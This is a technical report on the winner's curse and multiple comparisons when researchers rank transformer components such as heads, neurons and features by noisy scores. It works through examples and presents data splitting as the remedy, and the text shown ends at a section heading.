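# Winner's curse and multiple comparisons in top-k selection of model components

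## What is ranked and how a component gets its score

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and how they do it. Much of this work begins with top-k selection, in which the researcher scores every part of the model by how much it matters to the behaviour, ranks the parts by score and keeps the k highest. The scores are noisy because they come from a finite set of test prompts, and this noise causes two errors. Some parts that have nothing to do with the behaviour reach the top of the list by luck; these are called false discoveries. Parts that do matter tend to look more important than they are, because a part is more likely to make the list when luck has raised its score. This upward bias is called the winner's curse. Both errors get worse with more candidates and noisier scores.

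### Heads, neurons, features and edges

Almost all of these screens run on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. The parts of each layer read this vector and add their output to it. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one part's contribution and let the rest of the model run as before. In this report, a component is any part that a researcher can score on its own.

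Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token's position to a later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use widely, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. Mistral-7B, with about seven billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes a screen of all 960 heads in DeepSeek-7B-Chat, a model of similar size.

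A neuron is a single coordinate of a hidden vector. Many researchers use the word only for the units inside the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of those. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the word for any dimension of any hidden vector, so counts differ between papers. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It rewrites a hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Each direction is called a feature, and a dictionary for one layer commonly holds tens of thousands. Despite this larger pool, features did no better than ordinary neurons when Mueller and colleagues tried to locate specific variables in a model's computation.

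An edge is the connection through which one component reads another's output. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) searched 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small and kept 68. A circuit is a set of components and edges that together carry out a task. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe the usual search for a circuit as scoring all the candidates and then selecting from them.

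### Kinds of score

Probe accuracy measures whether a component's output contains some piece of information. The researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to read a label from that output, such as whether an answer is true, and measures how often the probe is right on prompts it wasn't trained on. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a method for making a model's answers more truthful, uses probes to decide which attention heads to adjust. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaces that method's logistic-regression probes with small neural networks, on the argument that more accurate probes help choose better heads. A high probe score does not show that the model uses the information.

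Many screens use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the values separate the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

The remaining scores are causal because they come from interfering with the model. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts, and records how much performance falls. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists both kinds of ablation as common measures of a component's importance.

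Activation patching swaps in the output that the component would have had on a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure in three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third run it processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's output restored from the clean run. If "Paris" comes back, that component matters. To put a number on this they use the logit difference (LD), the gap between the model's raw scores for "Paris" and for "Rome":

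patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the component restored none of the gap, and 1 means it restored all of it. Other researchers patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and measure the damage.

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, which takes a lot of compute with 32,000 edges. Gradient attribution, or attribution patching, estimates the effects instead. It multiplies the change in a component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric responds to a small change in that activation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports that this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model. The estimates are less accurate than exact patching. On a task of completing Python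 documentation, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects across edges (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. The error arises because the method treats a nonlinear response as linear, so using more prompts does not remove it.

Exact patching can rank components worse than its gradient approximation. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method's scores separated the circuit's edges from the rest. Exact edge patching reached an AUROC of 0.28, against 0.73 for its gradient approximation and 0.44 for random scores. One explanation they offer is that exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. If so, the noisier average cancelled the benefit of measuring each effect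 exactly. Another is that exact patching tests edges one at a time and so may miss how they act together, though the gradient method has the same weakness.

### The standard error of a score

Zhang and Nanda averaged their patching effects on GPT-2 small over 500 prompts. Another 500 would have given slightly different averages. The true effect of a component is the value that the score would take over all prompts of the kind under study, and the standard error says how far a score typically lands from it:

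standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of prompts and s is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

Prompt sets differ in size by far more than that. The training data for the shared task that Arad and colleagues report include 10,000 prompts for indirect object identification and 110 for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects. In indirect object identification, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If a head's patching effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of s = 0.3, its standard error is 0.003 with the larger set and 0.029 with the smaller. A head whose true effect is zero would then score above 0.05 about one time in 25 on the smaller set and practically never on the larger.

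Probe accuracy follows the same formula. Each prompt contributes a 1 or a 0, so s = √(p(1 − p)) for a true accuracy of p. A probe that only guesses between two labels has s = 0.5, so its standard error on 200 prompts is 0.035, and it will score above 57% about one time in 50. AUROC is an average over pairs of prompts, and some other scores are ratios of averages. For these, the researcher can estimate the standard error with the bootstrap, which involves repeatedly drawing prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the score each time, and measuring the spread of the results.

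The formula assumes that prompts are independent, but prompts made from templates often aren't. The arithmetic set in *MIB* uses six phrasings for each pair of numbers. If a component's effect depends mostly on the numbers, six phrasings give little more information than one, and a standard error computed as if they were independent is too small.

Syed and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of the attribution score, which makes sense if both helpful and harmful edges are of interest. But taking absolute values also biases noisy scores upward. An edge with a true effect of zero gets a positive score, about 0.8 standard errors on average if the researcher averages the scores before taking the absolute value, and more if the researcher takes absolute values first. One team in the shared task observed that attribution scores do change sign between samples of the same task.

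Researchers often judge a score against its noise by computing a p-value, which is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the component had no effect. A score two standard errors from zero has a p-value of about 0.05. That p-value applies to one component chosen in advance, but a screen tests hundreds or thousands of components.

### Top-k selection in practice

In *Head Pursuit* (NeurIPS 2025), Basile, Maiorca and colleagues set out to find the heads that specialise in a concept, such as country names or colours, and to control the model's output through them.

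Their score starts from the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector per token and converts the model's final hidden state into a prediction. They keep only the vectors for words that belong to the concept. For each head, an algorithm picks the vector that best matches the head's output across all prompts, fits the output with it, subtracts the fit and repeats the process on the remainder, typically for 50 rounds. The head's score is the share of the variance in its output that the chosen vectors explain. They then rank all heads, keep the top k and multiply their outputs by −1 to suppress the concept, or by a factor such as 5 to strengthen it.

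In Mistral-7B, they scored heads for country names on training questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, and tested the intervention on separate questions. Reversing 8 heads, 0.8% of the total, clearly damaged answers that were countries and damaged other answers less. For toxic language, they reversed 32 heads, about 3%. Toxic completions fell to 66% of their original number on one set of prompts and 49% on another. As a control, they reversed ten random sets of heads with the same number in each layer, and the medians were 113% and 95%. Results on images varied more. In a vision-language model, reversing 16 heads left 28% of the original accuracy on handwritten digits but 94% on textures.

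The study by Basile and colleagues is careful by the standards of the field. It uses separate questions and matched random sets, which make the main results hard to attribute to luck. But it gives error bars only for the random sets, so a reader cannot tell whether the eighth and ninth heads on the list differ by more than noise, or how much the size of the effect would change with another sample of questions.

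Other recent papers follow the same pattern with different scores. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) proposes switching off the top-k heads on every test input to reduce overconfident errors. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches individual heads and compares them with an equal number of random ones. A ranking has top heads even when no small group dominates. In the screen of 960 heads for information about the model's calibration, the best 48 held only 15.8% of the total predictive signal, and it took 526 to reach 80%. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* treats this as evidence against editing a handful of heads.

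### Whether there is an effect, and how large it is

A researcher may wrongly conclude from a ranking that the top components have an effect, or that their effects are as large as their scores. These two errors have different causes.

Top-k selection returns k components even when no component has an effect, so any of them may be false discoveries. A significance threshold alone does not prevent this. If none of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B had any effect on some behaviour, about 51 would still reach a p-value below 0.05. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. If the measured effects of 144 heads were only normally distributed noise, that rule would detect six or seven of them, however many prompts were averaged. In their experiment, every detected head belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped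 by hand, but most screens have no known circuit to check the results against.

Even when a component certainly has an effect, the size of that effect can remain uncertain. A component's score is its true effect plus an error, and selection favours components whose error happened to be positive. A stricter threshold removes false discoveries but does not correct the inflated scores of the components that pass it. With large prompt sets, effects so small that few people would care about them can also count as discoveries. For example, with 10,000 prompts and a standard deviation across prompts of s = 0.3, a head that restores 1% of the logit difference scores on average more than three standard errors above zero, which is enough to count as a discovery under most rules.

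### Earlier encounters with the problem

In the 1880s Francis Galton found that very tall parents had adult children who were taller than average but shorter than their parents, and that the children of very short parents were also closer to the average than their parents were. This regression toward the mean appears whenever someone picks extreme cases on one measurement and then looks at a second that correlates imperfectly with it. It therefore applies when someone picks components with extreme scores on one sample of prompts and then scores them on another.

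The winner's curse got its name from auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little on offshore leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Several companies would estimate the oil under the same tract, and the one with the highest estimate tended to win. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, even if each company's estimates are right on average. Geneticists adopted the term when they began scanning hundreds of thousands of DNA variants for links to a disease. The variants that passed the significance threshold often showed weaker effects in later samples.

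Brain-imaging studies typically divide the brain into thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and test each one for a response. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found apparently active voxels, which vanished once they corrected for the number of tests. Interpretability researchers have since obtained comparable results from neural networks with random weights. Also in 2009, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned against "circular analysis", in which researchers choose voxels because they respond strongly and then report the strength of the response from the same data. Ranking heads on one set of prompts and then measuring the top heads on that same set is also circular analysis.

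## Why the highest scores overstate the true effects

A component's score is its true effect plus noise that averages zero over repeated samples of prompts:

score = true effect + noise

Each head's score is the sum of its true effect and noise, so a head can rank high because either is large, and the top head usually ranks first because both are. The noise therefore averages zero over all heads but more than zero over the selected ones. If two heads have the same true effect, the one with the higher noise scores higher. When the noise is normal, that higher score is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. In *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms choose between tested options, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use Jensen's inequality to derive the general result that the highest of several noisy scores is on average at least as large as the highest true effect.

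Scores can be right on average and still be too high for the winners. Simpson (2022) explains why in *A Recipe for Disappointment*, an article on trials of teaching methods. Repeated trials of one method average out to its true effect, but someone who reads about a trial has only the result and must infer the true effect from it. Simpson simulated methods whose true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Among the trials with a measured effect of 0.6, the average true effect was 0.48, and about 1.5% of the true effects were negative. Because the true effects cluster around zero, more of them lie just below 0.6 than just above it, so a measured effect of 0.6 is more likely to have been raised by noise than lowered.

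### The best score when no component has an effect

If no component has any effect, every score is pure noise, and the best score is the largest of n random draws. Its average has no simple exact formula, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for normal noise, valid for n from 2 to 100 million:

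expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard errors

For 1,024 heads this comes to 3.25 standard errors. The companion formula for the spread gives a standard deviation of 0.35, so a best score from 2.9 to 3.6 standard errors would be unremarkable. A simpler, common rule, √(2 ln n), is only an upper bound, and it gives 3.7 for 1,024 heads. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen methods and rates this rule as very inaccurate for small samples.

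The expected maximum noise score grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is 2.6 standard errors for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 4.2 for the model's 36,864 MLP neurons. Although there are 256 times as many neurons as heads, about 2.5 times as many prompts would lower the neurons' expected maximum to that of the heads.

For example, suppose a probe is trained on each of 1,024 heads, and none of the heads contains any information about which of two labels is correct. The probes can then only guess. With 200 prompts, each probe's accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the best probe will reach about 61%.

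These figures assume that the noise is independent between components. In most screens it isn't, because the researcher scores every component on the same prompts, and a prompt on which the model is easily disturbed may raise many scores at once. A proof in *The graph alignment problem* (2024) splits equally correlated noise into a part that all the variables share and a separate part for each. The shared part moves all scores equally, so only the separate parts affect which component ranks first. With a correlation of ρ between components, the expected maximum is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the best of 1,024 heads averages 2.3 standard errors instead of 3.25. According to a comparison in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, independent noise is the worst case when there are many variables, so a calculation that assumes independence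 will usually exaggerate the bias somewhat.

### The linear formula and reliability

When components do have effects, the size of the bias depends on how much the true effects differ from each other compared with the noise. Suppose the true effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and every score has the same standard error SE. Then the average true effect of the components that got a particular score is

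expected true effect = mean + r × (score − mean)

r = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here the mean is the average over all components. The noise is unrelated to the true effects, so the variance of the scores is τ² + SE² and the covariance between score and true effect is τ². The line that best predicts the true effect from the score has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance, which is r. For normal distributions, this line gives the average true effect exactly at every score.

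The reliability of the scores, r, is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between components. If r is 0.8, a component that scored 0.5 above the mean has an expected true effect 0.4 above the mean. In Simpson's simulation, r = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, so a component that scored 0.6 has an expected true effect of 0.48.

If 1,024 heads have true effects with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the standard error is also 0.1, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.14. The highest-scoring head then scores 0.46 on average. True effects account for only half the variance in scores (r = 0.5), so that head's expected true effect is 0.23. With four times as many prompts, r rises to 0.8, the average top score falls to 0.36, and the expected true effect of the highest-scoring head rises to 0.29.

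Multiplying the score by r can also introduce bias. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) point out in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that, over repeated samples, the raw score is unbiased for any one component, while the shrunken score is too close to the mean. Among all components with a given score, however, the raw score is biased and the shrunken one is not. This second case applies to a researcher who has just picked components by their scores.

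After this correction, the selection rule no longer matters, because the formula already uses the component's score and passing the cutoff adds no information about its true effect. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes a check that simulated 10,000 experiments and counted only the statistically significant ones. The raw estimates were too high, but the shrunken ones were right on average for any threshold. However, the correction requires the right mean and spread of the true effects, and a normal distribution poorly describes a screen in which a few components matter and the rest do nothing.

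The researcher doesn't know τ, but can estimate r by correlating the components' scores from two independent sets of prompts of the same size. Each component's two scores contain the same true effect and separate noise, so their covariance across components is τ². Each set of scores has a variance of τ² + SE², so the expected correlation is τ² / (τ² + SE²), which equals r. This holds for any distribution of true effects, as long as both sets contain the same kind of prompts.

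A researcher with one set of 200 prompts can divide it into two halves, score every component on each half and correlate the results. That gives the reliability of scores from 100 prompts. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be, converts it to another number of prompts:

new r = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the factor by which the number of prompts grows. If the two halves correlate at 0.5, scores from all 200 prompts have a reliability of 0.67.

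### An example with 24 real heads

In a hypothetical example, a model has 1,024 heads. Removing any one of 24 heads lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.2 nats (natural-log units), making that answer about 18% less probable. The other 1,000 heads have no effect. The noise is normal, independent between heads, and has a standard deviation of 1 nat per prompt. The researcher knows how many heads matter and keeps the 24 with the highest scores.

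With 100 prompts, the standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1 nats. The cutoff that selects 24 heads is about 0.22 nats, or 2.2 standard errors above zero. Each of the 1,000 heads with no effect has a 1.4% chance of scoring that high, so about 14 of them are selected. Each of the 24 heads with a real effect has a 42% chance, so about 10 of them are selected. The selected heads have a mean score of 0.27 nats but a mean true effect of 0.08. If no head had any effect, the top 24 would still average 0.24, so 0.27 is barely higher than noise alone would produce.

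With 400 prompts, the standard error is half as large. Only about 3 of the 24 selected heads are false positives, and the mean score of 0.20 is close to the mean true effect of 0.18. The table also gives results for a smaller and a larger k.

| Prompts | k | False heads | Mean score (nats) | Mean true effect (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 24 | 14 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
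| 100 | 50 | 36 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 24 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 50 | 26 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

In the example, the researcher ranks heads by signed score. Ranking by absolute value would also select heads with large negative noise, which would raise the number of false heads from 14 to 16 with 100 prompts and k = 24.

Berman and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring the overstatement. With 100 prompts, the mean score of 0.27 is 0.19 above the true mean of the selected heads and 0.07 above 0.20, the true mean of the best possible selection. The difference of 0.12 is the reduction in true mean effect from selecting the wrong heads, which decision theorists call regret. A paper that reports "these heads have an effect of 0.27" makes the larger error of 0.19. With 400 prompts, the mean score is almost exactly 0.20, which would be a good estimate for the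 heads with real effects, but it still overstates the true mean of the selected set because three of the selected heads have no effect.

The usual 95% confidence intervals contain the true effect for only about 40% of the selected heads with 100 prompts, and about 86% with 400. With 100 prompts, the intervals for the 14 false heads all miss the true effect of zero, because a head with no effect needs a score of at least 2.2 standard errors to be selected and its interval extends only 1.96 standard errors below that score. Van Zwet and Cator proved that the intervals of significant results contain the truth less often than they should whenever the chance of detecting the effect was below 50%.

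### What makes the bias larger or smaller

Adding candidates that have no effect makes both errors worse. If the example had 10,000 ineffective components instead of 1,000, with the same 24 real ones and 100 prompts, about 19 or 20 of the top 24 would be ineffective. The mean score of the top 24 would rise to 0.32 nats, while their mean true effect would fall to 0.04. A researcher who moves from heads to neurons or sparse-autoencoder features without adding prompts should therefore expect the selected components to have higher scores but smaller true effects.

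More prompts help by reducing the noise and making the selection more accurate. In the example, quadrupling the prompts halves the standard error but reduces the overstatement for the top 24 by much more, from 0.19 nats to less than 0.03. With 1,600 prompts, the scores of the real heads hardly overlap with those of the other heads. The top 24 are then almost certainly the 24 real heads, and their mean score is right on average because luck no longer affects which heads are selected.

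How much a particular component's score is inflated depends on where its true effect lies relative to the cutoff. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper on experiments at Amazon, gives the average inflation among the times that a component passes a fixed cutoff:

inflation = SE × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (cutoff − true effect) / SE

φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve above z. With 100 prompts and a cutoff of 0.22 nats, a head with no effect that gets in has an inflation of 0.26 nats. A head with a true effect of 0.2 has an inflation of 0.09. If the model also had a head with a true effect of 0.5, it would pass almost every time, with an inflation of less than 0.001. Van Zwet and Cator proved the same pattern for absolute scores: the bias falls as the true effect grows, and it rises with the standard error and with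 the cutoff.

When components are compared by score, which is all a researcher sees, those near the cutoff are again overstated the most. With 400 prompts, the cutoff for the top 24 is 0.14 nats. A head that scores 0.14 has about a 36% chance of having a real effect, so its expected true effect is 0.07, half its score. A head that scores 0.20 almost certainly has a real effect, and its expected true effect is nearly 0.20.

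Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulated a choice between three options to measure how the bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. The true values were equally spaced, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. When all three options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The bias falls to 0.54 when the spacing is 1, 0.21 when it is 2 and 0.07 when it is 3. Their original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of 1 because of an error in the simulation, so the bias shrinks more slowly than they first reported. At a spacing of 1, the best option wins 73% of the time, so a researcher can often pick the best option and still overstate its value by about half a standard error.

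Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, likewise describe the bias as worst when many close competitors could have won. Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments and found that the uncorrected estimate performed best when the treatments differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. In a ranking of heads, then, a single head far ahead of the rest needs little correction, while a list whose scores decline smoothly needs a lot.

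A smaller k raises the cutoff, which keeps out false heads but means that each head needs more luck to get in. With 100 prompts, keeping out false heads matters more, so the mean true effect is 39% of the mean score for the top 10, 31% for the top 24 and 24% for the top 50. With 400 prompts, the top 10 contain practically no false heads, but their scores still overstate their effects by about a quarter, more than in the top 24. This is because all 24 real heads have the same true effect, so the 10 with the highest scores are the ones whose scores were raised most by chance.

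A strict significance threshold can also make the winner's curse worse, because a real effect that is small compared with its standard error can pass only with a lot of luck. *The projack*, a paper on correcting rankings in genetics, where thresholds must allow for thousands or even millions of tests, describes the resulting bias as potentially extreme.

Noise usually differs between components as well. If a researcher averages a sparse-autoencoder feature's effect only over the prompts on which it is active, a rarely active feature has a much noisier score than a common one. Noisy components are then overrepresented among the highest scores. Suppose none of 1,000 components has any effect, and 100 of them have twice the standard error of the rest. Those 100 will take about 13 of the top 24 places.

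The linear formula deals with this by giving each component its own r, as Kessler does for experiments of different sizes. If the true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, a component with a score of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.10 has r = 0.5 and an expected true effect of 0.15. Another with a score of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.05 has r = 0.8 and an expected true effect of 0.20, so it is the better choice despite its lower score. Simpson reports such reversals among real trials of teaching methods. When all components have the same r, shrinkage changes the scores but not their order.

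### Why averaging over the top k does not remove the bias

Researchers often report the mean effect of the selected components, but this is also overstated. Averaging reduces noise when positive and negative errors cancel, and they don't cancel here because components with positive errors are more likely to be selected. In the example with 100 prompts, the noise in the scores of the selected heads averages 2.6 standard errors for the false heads and 0.9 for the real ones. The mean score of all 24 is therefore too high by about 1.9 standard errors, or 0.19 nats.

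Averaging makes the result look more precise. The usual standard error of a mean over 24 independent scores is 0.1/√24 = 0.02 nats, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.31. This interval excludes the true mean of 0.08.

Removing all 24 heads at once and measuring the damage on the same prompts doesn't correct the overestimate either. If the heads' effects add up, the joint effect on those prompts is the sum of the 24 scores, about 6.5 nats, while the true joint effect is about 2.0. In a real model, heads often interact, so the joint effect may be larger or smaller than the sum, but the researcher would still be measuring it on the prompts used to select the heads.

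Technology companies have the same problem when they add up the gains from new features. They typically test each feature on a random sample of users, launch the ones that do well and credit the team with the measured gains. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing such experiments, cites Lee and Shen's 2018 work on how adding up only the significant results inflates the total. Kessler proved that the sum over launched features is biased upward under normal noise, and applied the linear formula to features that Amazon tested in 2023. The corrected total was 41% of the raw total. For individual product groups, the corrected figures ranged from 20% to 58% of the raw ones, so the bias also distorted comparisons between teams. These estimates assume that true effects are normally distributed, and Kessler did not check them against new measurements.

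## Dividing the prompts between selection and measurement

A researcher can avoid the winner's curse by measuring the selected components on prompts that were not used to select them. Statisticians call this data splitting. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), a paper on how physicists judge unexpected signals in their data, describes it as the oldest and simplest solution to the problem. Splitting prevents circular analysis, also called double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods, quotes Tjalling Koopmans complaining about the practice in 1949 and cites recent evidence that it remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

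### The procedure

Data splitting has four steps, and their order matters:

1. Before computing any score, put each prompt in the discovery set or the confirmation set. Also decide on the score, on k and on how to measure the selected components.
2. Score every component on the discovery set and keep the k highest.
3. Save the list and stop changing it.
4. Measure the listed components once on the confirmation set and report the result, whatever it is.

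A fixed rule for step 1 prevents anyone from redrawing the split after a disappointing result. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how language models explain their own answers, splits 2,116 items by a hash of their identifiers. A hash turns an identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier, so each item stays in the same set however often the code runs. The code runs on the test items only when given an explicit command, does not repeat a completed run, and allows only three runs on them in total.

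Screens that use probes need a third set of prompts. The researcher trains each probe on one set and measures its accuracy on another. If the researcher then ranks 1,024 heads by that accuracy, the second set becomes the discovery set, and the best probe's accuracy is not a confirmed result even though the probe wasn't trained on those prompts. In the earlier example, where all the probes guess, the best one scores 61% on the second set, and it takes a third set to show that its real accuracy is 50%.

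### Why the second measurement is unbiased

A head reaches the top of the list partly because the discovery prompts happened to favour it. The confirmation prompts are a separate sample, so a head's luck on the first set has no bearing on its luck on the second. Averaged over possible confirmation sets, each head on the list therefore scores its true effect:

E[confirmation score of head i | discovery set] = true effect of head i

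The vertical bar means "given", so the equation holds for whatever list the discovery set produced. The second measurement is unbiased under any selection rule, whether the researcher ranks heads by score, runs a greedy search or picks heads by eye from a plot. The equation also holds for the average over the list and for the effect of removing all the heads at once.

*A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) makes the same argument for significance tests. Suppose someone tosses a coin, sees mostly heads and then uses the same tosses to test for a bias toward heads. They will conclude too often that a fair coin is biased, because if they had seen mostly tails, they would have tested for the opposite bias. The test should therefore control the error rate among the hypotheses that people choose to test. If they use separate data for choosing and testing, that rate equals the ordinary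 error rate, so the usual p-values and confidence intervals are valid.

An unbiased measurement can still be noisy. It also applies only to the frozen list, which may not contain the best heads, and to prompts like those in the confirmation set.

### What the split costs

The example from the previous section had 24 heads with a true effect of 0.2 nats among 1,000 heads with none. If a researcher ranks the heads on all 400 prompts, the top 24 include about 21 of the heads with a true effect. With 200 prompts for discovery and 200 for confirmation, the standard error of each score rises from 0.05 to 0.07 nats, and the top 24 include about 16 heads with a true effect and 8 with none. Those 24 heads average 0.22 nats on the discovery half and 0.13 on the confirmation half. The confirmation average matches their true average effect, since 16 heads at 0.2 and 8 at zero average 0.13.

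| Discovery prompts | Confirmation prompts | Real heads in top 24 | Mean score, discovery | Expected mean score, confirmation | Standard error of that mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 300 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 200 | 16 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.014 |
| 300 | 100 | 19 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0 | 21 | 0.20 | none | none |

The standard errors assume that noise is independent between heads. If it isn't, the researcher can average the effects of the listed heads within each prompt and compute the standard error across prompts.

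In this example, splitting the prompts lowers the true mean of the selected heads by more than the bias it removes. Without a split, the top 24 heads have a true mean of 0.18 nats and a mean score of 0.20, a small overstatement. With an even split, the true mean falls to 0.13. Someone who only wanted the best list of 24 heads should not split. But the researcher doesn't know in advance how many heads matter. If none did, the top 24 would still have an average score of about 0.12 nats on all 400 prompts, while their average on a confirmation set would be near zero.

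*Selective Inference via Marginal Screening for High Dimensional Classification* (2019), which covers testing variables after a screen has selected them from many, points out that splitting weakens both steps because each gets only part of the data. Here, the test can still separate most of the real heads from the false ones. If the researcher requires a score of at least two standard errors on the confirmation half, about 13 of the 16 real heads pass, along with almost always at most one of the 8 false ones.

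The best ratio depends on what limits the study. If the number of prompts is fixed, as with a dataset of exam questions, using more of them for discovery gives a better list but a less precise measurement of it, as the table shows. If templates can produce as many prompts as needed, the limit is usually computing time, and confirmation adds little because it involves only the selected components. Patching 1,024 heads on 400 prompts takes 409,600 runs of the model. Patching the top 24 on 400 new prompts adds 9,600 runs, or about 2%, so there is no reason to take confirmation prompts out of the discovery set.

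Recent studies often give more prompts to measurement than to selection. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a search for up to 12 of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M, a small language model. In each of four conditions, the search used 96 prompts and the final evaluation used 192. The evaluation is therefore fairly precise, but a search over that many heads with 96 prompts is likely to miss some important heads.

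### Which prompts to keep together

A split works only if the noise in the two sets is independent. Prompts that share a template, a name or a source question tend to raise or lower the same scores together, so putting some of them in each set carries part of the noise across. For normal noise, the amount is easy to calculate:

inflation left on the confirmation set = shared fraction of the noise variance × inflation on the discovery set

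Suppose half of the noise variance in the example comes from the choice of templates, and both halves of the prompts use the same templates. The discovery score of 0.22 is 0.09 too high, so the confirmation score will be about 0.045 too high, at 0.18 instead of 0.13. If the researcher cares only about those templates, their influence is part of the true effect and there is no bias, but most papers make claims that extend beyond the templates they tested.

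*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a paper on detecting false answers from language models, measures leakage through shared entities. The test data contain several questions about each person. When the researchers split the questions at random, a small neural network that detects false answers from Llama reached an AUROC of 0.904. When they kept all questions about a person on the same side of the split, it reached 0.765. The AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.681 for Mistral and from 0.863 to 0.713 for Qwen. The researchers warn that the two kinds of figure are not fully comparable, because one comes from a single held-out set and the other from a rotation through several. A second detector, based on perturbing the model, lost less than 0.03 under the same change of split. This suggests that leakage explains most of the neural network's drop, and that flexible probes are more vulnerable to it.

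Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset that stores each example as two nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. A random split often puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that has learned the first prompt then wrongly gives the second the same label. At layer 8, probe accuracy was 0.244 with the random split, far below chance, but 0.56 when both prompts were kept in the same set. The best layer reached about 0.88. A researcher who used the random split to choose a layer would have ranked layers largely by how well their probes recognised near-copies.

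Prompts should be split by the largest thing they have in common. This could be the template if there are several templates, the person the prompts are about, or the whole conversation if later turns depend on earlier ones. The bootstrap for confidence intervals should resample the same units.

Splitting the prompts by template makes a drop in a component's score harder to interpret. The score may fall on the confirmation set because chance inflated it during selection, or because the component has less effect with other wordings. Two confirmation sets can separate these explanations, one with new prompts from the old templates and one with prompts from new templates. A drop on the first is the winner's curse, and any further drop on the second shows that the effect depends on the wording.

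### A third set for k, layers and thresholds

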